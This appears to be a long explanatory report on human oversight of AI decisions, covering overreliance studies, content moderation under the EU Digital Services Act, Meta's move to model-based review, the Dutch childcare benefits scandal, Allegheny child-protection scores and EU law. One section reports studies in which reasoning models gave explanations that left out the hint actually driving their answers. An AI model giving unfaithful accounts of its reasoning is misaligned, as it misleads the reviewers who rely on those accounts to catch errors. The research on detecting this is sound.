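Average accuracy also doesn't show whether people are checking an AI system's answers better or just accepting more of them. Suppose the system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They will be right 66% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). If an explanation makes them accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, they will be right 72% of the time. Their accuracy has risen by 6 percentage points, but their overreliance, the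 share of wrong answers they accept, has risen from 50% to 60%. Such an explanation would help productivity but would be a poor safeguard, because people would catch fewer of the system's errors.

### Why the combination often does worse than the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. This does not mean that human review usually makes matters worse than having no AI. Explanations made no significant difference to the result, but it did matter whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was, the combination fell 0.54 below it.

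Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would fit these results, since people and AI together did better than the AI alone only on the birds, the task people were good at.

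The pooled experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. But average accuracy gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who makes many small mistakes but catches an error that would have killed a patient could still be worth having, even though that reviewer would lower the average accuracy measured in these experiments.

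Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. They found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, and that only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on which answers were right. Without this feedback, participants could hardly learn when to trust the AI.

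In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. One possible reason is that explanations contain clues, such as a kind of highlight that tends to accompany mistakes, and feedback lets people learn what those clues mean.

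None of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the experiments that gave it may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Still, if Berger and colleagues are right, the same explanation could help the Swedish radiologists and mislead a content reviewer. The radiologists got feedback from biopsies, but a reviewer who dismisses a flagged conversation will rarely find out what the user did next.

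### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make the best case for explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people who accept a wrong answer from an AI are often making a reasonable choice about effort, because checking an explanation takes work. Many earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much work to check as the task itself. For example, reading a written argument about a passage can be as tiring as reading the passage. On this view, those experiments found no benefit because the explanations saved people no effort.

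Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path to the suggested exit drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the error.

The drawn path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in easy and medium ones. Solving a hard maze unaided is slow, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is fairly quick. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and it did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

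In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may be a little higher, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever a machine suggests.

Overreliance was also lower when participants earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. A simple version of the theory explains why. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five and checking always reveals the right answer, a check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. People will check when that amount seems worth the effort. A lawyer deciding whether to read every case cited in an AI draft also has to weigh the effort of checking against its expected benefit.

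The five studies had 731 participants, but solving mazes with an AI is not a task people do at work. The more important limit is that a path through a wall proves the answer is wrong, and the reader needs no expertise to see the error or judgement to interpret it. The heat maps in the *JAMA* experiment contained a clue to the model's bias, but it did not establish anything about the patient. This difference could explain why highlighting worked in the maze studies but not in the *JAMA* experiment. It also suggests testing any proposed explanation by whether a reviewer who reads it can establish that the answer is wrong in less time than it would take to produce the answer.

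A link to the exact page of a court decision passes the test outside the laboratory, and so does Caper's record of which files a command changed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw the AI's complete solution than when they saw only part of it. This also fits the theory, because a full solution gives the reader more places to find a mistake.

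### Making people decide first

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

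The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, the results for picking the ingredient were as follows:

| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
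| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better. Over all the meals, people gave 57% right answers with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that right answers fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was correct. People who think harder about a suggestion will sometimes reject a correct one.

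That trade-off may be worthwhile for a safeguard, where accepting a harmful error does more harm than rejecting sound advice. It may not be worthwhile in routine work with a reliable system. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A manager who chose a review tool based on staff preference could therefore easily pick the least safe one.

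A 30-second wait on each of the 509 flags in the first section's worked example would also add more than four hours to 17 hours of reviewing. Making reviewers write down their own verdict first could take even longer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such interruptions can also increase mental strain and reduce performance if they are excessive. Using them only for high-stakes cases would limit these problems.

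Forcing designs do not always work, because they can make reviewers pause without making them think. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about violence by psychiatric patients. They failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing designs.

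### Written reasons that leave out the real one

Language models now give fluent written explanations for their answers, but these can fail in two ways. An explanation may be unsound and so support a wrong answer. It may also be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out what actually produced the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but writes that the applicant missed two payments. A reviewer who confirms the missed payments will approve the refusal without noticing the bias.

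Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer could not have identified them by looking for short explanations.

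Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. The test also used hints that a model could follow without writing out its reasoning. When the evaluation group METR repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated to use that way, the written reasoning almost always revealed them. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about a long plan, such as an agent's attempt to get round a restriction, than about a quick judgement. Deciding whether a short message breaks a rule is a quick judgement, so a moderation model's stated reason deserves more caution.

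People's written reasons can also omit what led to their decision. Most of the causal-inference specialists in Anthropic's experiment justified their choices with the agent's arguments but did not mention the agent. An organisation that keeps both the model's reasons and the reviewer's may therefore still have no record of the main cause of a decision.

Bad explanations can mislead even careful readers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or a search engine. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate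 overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

The researchers then showed people arguments for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with a search engine. A reviewer who sees an argument on each side can tell that the answer is open to dispute, but still needs evidence from outside the model to find out which argument is right.

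## Social media: automated removal, human appeal and stated reasons

Social media companies have combined classifiers, human review and stated reasons for longer, and on far more items, than most other operators. Moderators removed more than 204 million posts from Reddit alone in the first half of 2025, according to Alsup's *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (2026).

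People write most of these posts, but their moderation is still relevant to AI. OpenAI deals with violent ChatGPT users in much the same order, with a classifier, then a reviewer, then a ban and an appeal. Language models have taken over much of the reviewing at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives users a right to reasons and an appeal, also applies beyond social media. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Appeals also give platforms some of the feedback that reviewers of AI output mostly lack.

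### One post, from score to outside appeal

Suppose someone comments "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends" under a friend's post about a television series. A classifier gives the comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook used these scores in 2022. If a comment scored above a first threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it scored above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it immediately and warned the user. A user who had recently broken the rules once before also could not post for a day.

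A comment below both thresholds could still be removed if another user reported it. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), Meta has long used both software and people, many of them employed by contractors, to decide such cases, and people usually handle appeals. Human review of an automatic deletion therefore typically happens after the deletion, and only if the user asks for it. An appeal against a removal is serial review, so it can only restore posts.

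If the appeal fails, a user in the EU can go to an independent dispute body instead of a court. These bodies can also review account suspensions and decisions to leave a reported post online, as Stanford's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, recently cut its average turnaround by two weeks, so the average must have been longer than two weeks before. After a delay that long, there may be little value in restoring some posts, such as a joke about a television series.

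### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* give the main contents:

- the type of restriction, such as removal
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
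- whether the platform used software to find the post or to make the decision
- the law or the clause of the platform's terms that it applied, and why the post falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

This is an explanation of how the platform applied its rules, not of how the classifier reached its score. For the joke, the platform would have to name its rule on threats and explain why the comment broke it, but not disclose that the word "kill" had raised the score. This kind of explanation is probably more useful for an appeal. The commenter knows it was a joke between friends and can see at once that the stated reason is wrong, whereas a list of weighted words would give them little to argue with.

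Platforms do not always give reasons of this quality. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a practitioner complains that TikTok tells users only that they have violated its Community Guidelines. Users can press a button to appeal, the practitioner says, but do not know what happens next.

Platforms also send their statements to a public database, without personal data. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the database's format against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve, and found that it fully covers four. The format has no field for the user's options for redress, although the notice to the user must include them. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that the database's categories overlap and fit platforms' own rules poorly, which may partly explain why platforms so often choose a catch-all category. That finding rests partly on a classifier that agreed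 only modestly with a single human annotator. But the Commission also sees problems, and it discussed category labels and data quality with the platforms in December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

The database records whether each decision was automated, but the number of automated decisions does not measure how much harm the software prevents. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal. Many of those terms have little to do with harm. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million explanations for removals on Reddit and found that bots had posted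 86% of them. More than half of the bots' explanations were about the user's account, for example that it was too new, and only about 0.5% were about harmful or illegal content.

### How often platforms reverse their decisions

The Commission's figures cover appeals to the platforms and to outside bodies. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* gives an earlier figure for TikTok and Meta, and *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers the blogging service Tumblr, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers its own cases.

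| Period | Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years of the Act | Platforms | 165 million | 30% |
| Second half of 2024 | TikTok and Meta | 16 million | 35% |
| First half of 2025 | Tumblr | 7,656 | 43% |
| Second half of 2025 | Very large platforms that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39% |
| First half of 2025 | Outside bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases) | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
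| October 2025 to September 2026 | Appeals Centre Europe | 43,000 received | 74% of those where it could review the content |

None of these percentages is the share of removals that were wrong. If a platform removes a million posts, gets 30,000 appeals and restores 12,000 posts, it has reversed 40% of the decisions that users appealed but only 1.2% of its removals. The share of mistakes could be close to 1.2% if nearly everyone with a good case appeals, or far higher if most of them don't. The rate among appeals also depends on how a platform counts appeals. Tumblr's 43% becomes 52% without duplicate appeals.

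Reversal rates are as ambiguous as override rates, since a low rate could mean that removals were accurate or that platforms reviewed appeals carelessly. The outside bodies reverse decisions more often, which suggests that platforms still leave many mistakes uncorrected, but people who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

Missing evidence could also distort the 74%. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that were no longer public and received two. It can reach a reasoned decision only on posts it can see, so nobody knows whether it would overturn the same share of the rest. Hong writes for Courthouse News that platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith, and that repeated refusals to provide evidence could attract regulators' attention. But the bodies' decisions are not binding, and Appeals Centre Europe says it is unclear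 how far platforms carry them out, so a ruling in a user's favour may change nothing.

Appeals are also a poor guide to missed harm, since someone who posts abuse has no reason to complain that it is still up. Somebody else has to report the post and then dispute the platform's refusal to act. Appeals Centre Europe's cases include homophobic abuse that platforms had left online, as well as satire that automated systems had removed. The number of such complaints depends partly on how easy they are to make. Meta has committed to making reporting and complaints on Facebook and Instagram more accessible, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, so a future rise in either could come from easier access rather than worse moderation.

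### Comments just above and just below the threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments that scored just above Facebook's deletion threshold with comments that scored just below it, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If the threshold were 0.90, a comment scoring 0.901 would be hardly any worse than one scoring 0.899, but Facebook would be much more likely to delete it. If what happens afterwards differs sharply between the two, the deletion is probably the reason. Comparing users whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threats differ from people who don't.

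The threshold does not decide every case, since user reports can bring down comments below it and other systems can protect comments above it. The researchers allowed for this by dividing one jump by another:

$$\text{effect of deletion}=\frac{E[Y\mid S=t+\epsilon]-E[Y\mid S=t-\epsilon]}{E[X\mid S=t+\epsilon]-E[X\mid S=t-\epsilon]}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $t$ is the threshold and $\epsilon$ is a very small distance from it. $X$ is 1 if Facebook deleted the comment and 0 if it did not, $Y$ is the number of later violations, and $E$ means the average. Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 60% and lowers later violations by an average of 0.05 per user. Then 40% of users had a comment deleted because of the threshold, so each of those deletions prevented 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125 violations on average.

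The study used 412 million public comments and posts that American adults made in the summer of 2022. A violation here means a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| | Later violations just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | Later comments just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | 13 | −4.6 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 | 27.7 | −13.2 |

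Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week. They also commented about a third less, which may explain part of the drop. After 28 days, deletion no longer had a clear effect on how much they posted, but they still averaged 0.19 fewer violations. So these users seem to have returned to posting and broken the rules less often.

In short threads, deletion prevented about 0.95 violations, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.6. Most of the reduction came from people other than the author of the deleted comment. Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything, so fear of punishment is an unlikely cause. More probably, they never saw the threat and had nothing to retaliate against. Longer threads showed no clear effect, and neither did hiding comments at the lower threshold.

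This is strong evidence that automatic deletion changes behaviour, but it does not extend to comments far from the threshold, such as explicit death threats. It also covers only violations that Facebook detected, so a user who learned to spell "kill" with a number in place of a letter would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. Nobody measured whether the targets of the threats were safer or less distressed.

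### Whether giving a reason changes behaviour

Facebook's warning came with the deletion, so the study can't separate their effects. Reddit offers a better comparison because its moderators explain some removals and not others. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations were associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots.

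The effect of explanations is hard to isolate because moderators choose when to give them. They may explain a removal to a newcomer who got the title format wrong but remove a troll's post without comment. The newcomer would probably have broken fewer rules than the troll afterwards even without the explanation. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they can measure, but Reddit doesn't record whether a user meant well.

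Comparing the same users before and after a removal does not solve this problem, because someone who posts an insult on a bad day will probably behave better the next week whether or not a moderator steps in. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, got round this in one Reddit community by using the unpredictable time that moderators take to act. They found that removal reduced later rule-breaking, but they did not test the effect of explanations.

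*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a survey, found that users who received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to post again. This makes it less likely that explanations appear to work only because annoyed users leave and so break no more rules. Public explanations may encourage onlookers too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) found that people who had seen explanations addressed to others went on to post more than similar people who had not.

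Newer research mostly agrees. Alsup describes Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu's study of about 10,000 Reddit users, in which removals were followed by fewer violations and better-rated posts, especially when users received explanations or guidelines. Zhou and colleagues found that messages giving a cause were associated with fewer repeat violations, but long, elaborate ones were associated with more, particularly after harmful or illegal posts. They also found that users complied more often after a notice from a bot than after one from a person, perhaps because a bot's notice feels less like a personal judgement.

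That last result does not prove that platforms should replace their moderators with bots. Bots mostly handled problems such as new accounts. Their advantage persisted within each category of violation, but people may still have dealt with the more hostile users. Zhou and colleagues also counted users as compliant if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor had many more posts removed, so users who only got better at evading moderators would count as compliant.

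None of these studies assigned explanations at random. A platform could do this by giving reasons to a random half of the users whose posts it removed, although in the EU it would have to leave users entitled to a statement under Article 17 out of the experiment.

### Less enforcement in 2025, fewer reviewers in 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and that it would act on less severe ones mainly when users reported them. In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points.

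A platform that removes fewer posts will remove fewer by mistake, so the first figure does not show that Meta's judgement improved. The figures for views are more informative because Meta estimates them from a sample of what people see, including posts that no check flagged. They suggest a modest increase in harmful material. But Meta itself labels the sample, under rules on hateful speech that it relaxed at the same time, so the figures leave out abuse that it now permits.

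Few independent measurements exist, and the best known concern X, which cut its safety teams after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital rights campaign network APC, cites counts by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which slurs against gay men rose by 58% and slurs against transgender people by 62%. Word counts cannot separate abuse from posts that quote or discuss it. X also readmitted banned users in the same period, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole increase.

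Meta then began replacing reviewers with language models. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the models were handling about half of the requests that used to go to people, which could eventually save Meta billions of dollars a year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applied the report's 90% figure to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) makes clear that it refers to the review workload for particular formats.

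Five months later, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. They said that the models often missed nuance and took down posts that broke no rule, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

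Both sides could be right, because Meta's tests measure the first decision, whereas the employees are also describing what happens afterwards. Suppose human reviewers made 100 mistakes and appeals corrected 40, leaving 60. If the models made only 87 mistakes but an understaffed appeals team corrected 20, 67 would remain. Neither account is independent, and the employees may have seen an unusually large share of failures because failures are what reach them.

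### Errors in other languages

The employees told the Guardian that the models did worst in languages other than English. Meta answered that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules. This doesn't address their claim, because a company can apply the same rule to everyone and still make more mistakes in Amharic than in English.

The average could improve by 13% even if the models did worse than people in every language except English. Suppose, with invented figures, that four fifths of decisions were in English and that people had been equally accurate in English and in other languages. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes than people in English and 15% more in other languages, they would still make 13% fewer overall (0.8 × −20 + 0.2 × 15 = −13). Meta could answer the criticism by publishing the real figures for each language.

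Errors can also differ between groups who speak the same language. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers handled dialects and context poorly. If a phrase that is friendly within one group resembles an insult in the classifier's training data, members of that group will lose more harmless posts.

APC argues that the consequences are worst in the Global South, where online abuse has repeatedly turned into persecution offline. The strongest reply is that human moderation was uneven too. APC itself lists chronic understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow appeals in many of these countries before the recent cuts. Even a mediocre model might be an improvement for a language in which Meta had almost no reviewers, provided the model handles the language well enough and somebody who speaks it is left to handle appeals.

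### The harm to reviewers

Human review also harms some of the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to evidence made public in December 2024. Those moderators were suing Meta and its contractor, so the diagnoses cannot show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

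Spence and colleagues surveyed a broader group of moderators in a study published in 2024. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be worse off. This is the pattern one would expect if the material caused the distress, though a survey at one point in time cannot prove that it did.

Automation should therefore help if it reduces the disturbing material each reviewer sees. Meta's models have probably reduced total exposure by taking over more than half of the requests, but if the company also halves its staff, each remaining reviewer sees as many posts as before. Exposure also depends on which posts the models take over. For example, a reviewer might check 400 posts a day, of which 20 are disturbing. If the models take over only easy, harmless posts and the reviewer still checks 400, the number of disturbing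 ones could double to 40. If they take over the obvious atrocities and leave disputed jokes and satire, the number could fall close to zero. Platforms could measure exposure by counting the disturbing items each reviewer opens in a shift.

Building the classifiers also exposes people to harmful material. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter that OpenAI was developing. A classifier trained on such labels can make billions of later decisions, but people have to label new examples when the rules or the material change.

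*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur as saying that people object when moderators suffer, but also when AI takes over and jobs and accountability disappear. Protecting moderators conflicts less with preserving jobs and accountability if platforms divide the work by type of material. Software could remove near-copies of known abuse without anyone having to see them again, while people handle appeals, where context matters most and the posts are probably less gruesome. A platform that cuts its appeals staff along with its other reviewers loses much of this benefit.

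## Public decisions and Europe's rules on oversight and explanation

A family that loses a benefit or comes under suspicion of child neglect has far more at stake than a Facebook user who loses a post, and it cannot switch to another government. Public bodies often use a model to score or select cases and leave the decision to an official. European law treats that official as an important safeguard, but a Dutch and an American case had very different results.

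### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had misused childcare benefits. It demanded the money back, which drove many into debt. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to help choose which applications to check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

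An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why a score was high. Parents had to prove their claims were correct, but often could not find out what was in doubt. A year of childcare paperwork often contains a mistake, and an official who knows only that a file is suspicious may keep looking until they find one.

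The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, dealt mainly with law and policy. Parliament had passed a benefits law that made almost no allowance for hardship. The tax authority applied it on an all-or-nothing basis, so parents who could not account for a small part of their costs lost the whole benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again blamed parliament, government and the courts, and warned that something similar could happen again.

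The biased model affected which families the tax authority investigated, but law and policy determined how much a family had to repay for a mistake. Under the all-or-nothing rule, for example, a family that received €10,000 and could not document €500 of its costs owed the full €10,000, however it had come to the authority's attention. A perfectly accurate model would also have flagged this family, which would still have owed €10,000.

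The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, including more than 200 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected their agency. Those investigations began with the agency, not with the parents' risk scores. It is unclear how many of the affected families the model selected, and therefore how much smaller the scandal would have been without it. But in the example, an official with the power to reclaim only the €500 would have prevented most of the damage, even if the selection had stayed biased.

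### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, they have used a model that estimates, from public records, the risk that a child will be the subject of another report or end up in care. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of a child going into care is high enough, the screener also sees the label "mandatory" and needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

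For a time, a fault made some of the model's inputs appear as zero, so screeners saw the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores, which let them compare families who had the same displayed score but different correct scores. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated both groups equally often.

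| What the screen showed | Which families | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Those who should not have had it | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | Those whose correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | All others | about 30% |

The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Families who should have had the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed. The screeners' extra suspicion of these families also seems to have been justified. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

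They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated families with such scores less often only in the highest range, and even there they investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those investigations may have been right for other reasons, since the call could contain worrying information. But the Allegheny results are much less reassuring about unjustified suspicion, the error that harmed the Dutch parents.

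The screeners did take the model into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the families whose correct score called for the label, up from 58% of comparable families before. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, while the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%. These figures do not measure injuries to children, and the "correct" score is only a prediction.

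De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still use the call and the county's records. The fault had put zeros into the model but left the records intact, so a screener who opened them could find the history the model had missed. The screeners had also learned the job before the model existed, and people who join later may not have that skill. The model gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led screeners to think they did not need to open the records.

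### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review, give their side and contest the result.

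In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee press a button after each automated verdict. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

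After this judgment, an employee's involvement is no longer enough to take a score outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how much the score influences the outcome, but the Court gave no percentage. Article 22 would probably cover a bank that refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, but it might not cover one that refused 60.

It is also uncertain how the judgment would apply to a model like the Dutch one, which chose applications for checking but did not stop anyone's benefit. The case for applying Article 22 would be strong if officials stopped payments for nearly everyone the model selected, and weaker if they cleared most of them. Article 22 would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule in either case.

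### What the person must learn about the decision

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked.

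The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. It may be enough to state how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. If the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

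The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. The explanation also goes to someone who can use it. If a customer learns that she would have passed with three years at the same address instead of one, and she has lived there for ten, she can see that the data are wrong. Clinicians looking at a heat map had no such private knowledge to check it against. A counterfactual is less useful to someone whose data are correct but who thinks the rule is unfair, because it does not justify using the address at all.

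This right covers only automated decisions. If an official has real influence over the outcome, the organisation may no longer have to explain the model's part in it, so adding human review could leave the person affected without an explanation.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, closes part of this gap. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide on public benefits, credit or jobs. When a decision made with one of these systems seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this applies even when a human was involved, and the organisation that used the system, not the developer, must provide the explanation.

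Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

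Knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect people from it, and it may be difficult to prove that a reviewer gave in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that such proof requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In hiring, for example, that depends on what counts as fair, and it is unclear whether an employer's overseer has to adopt the developer's view of fairness.

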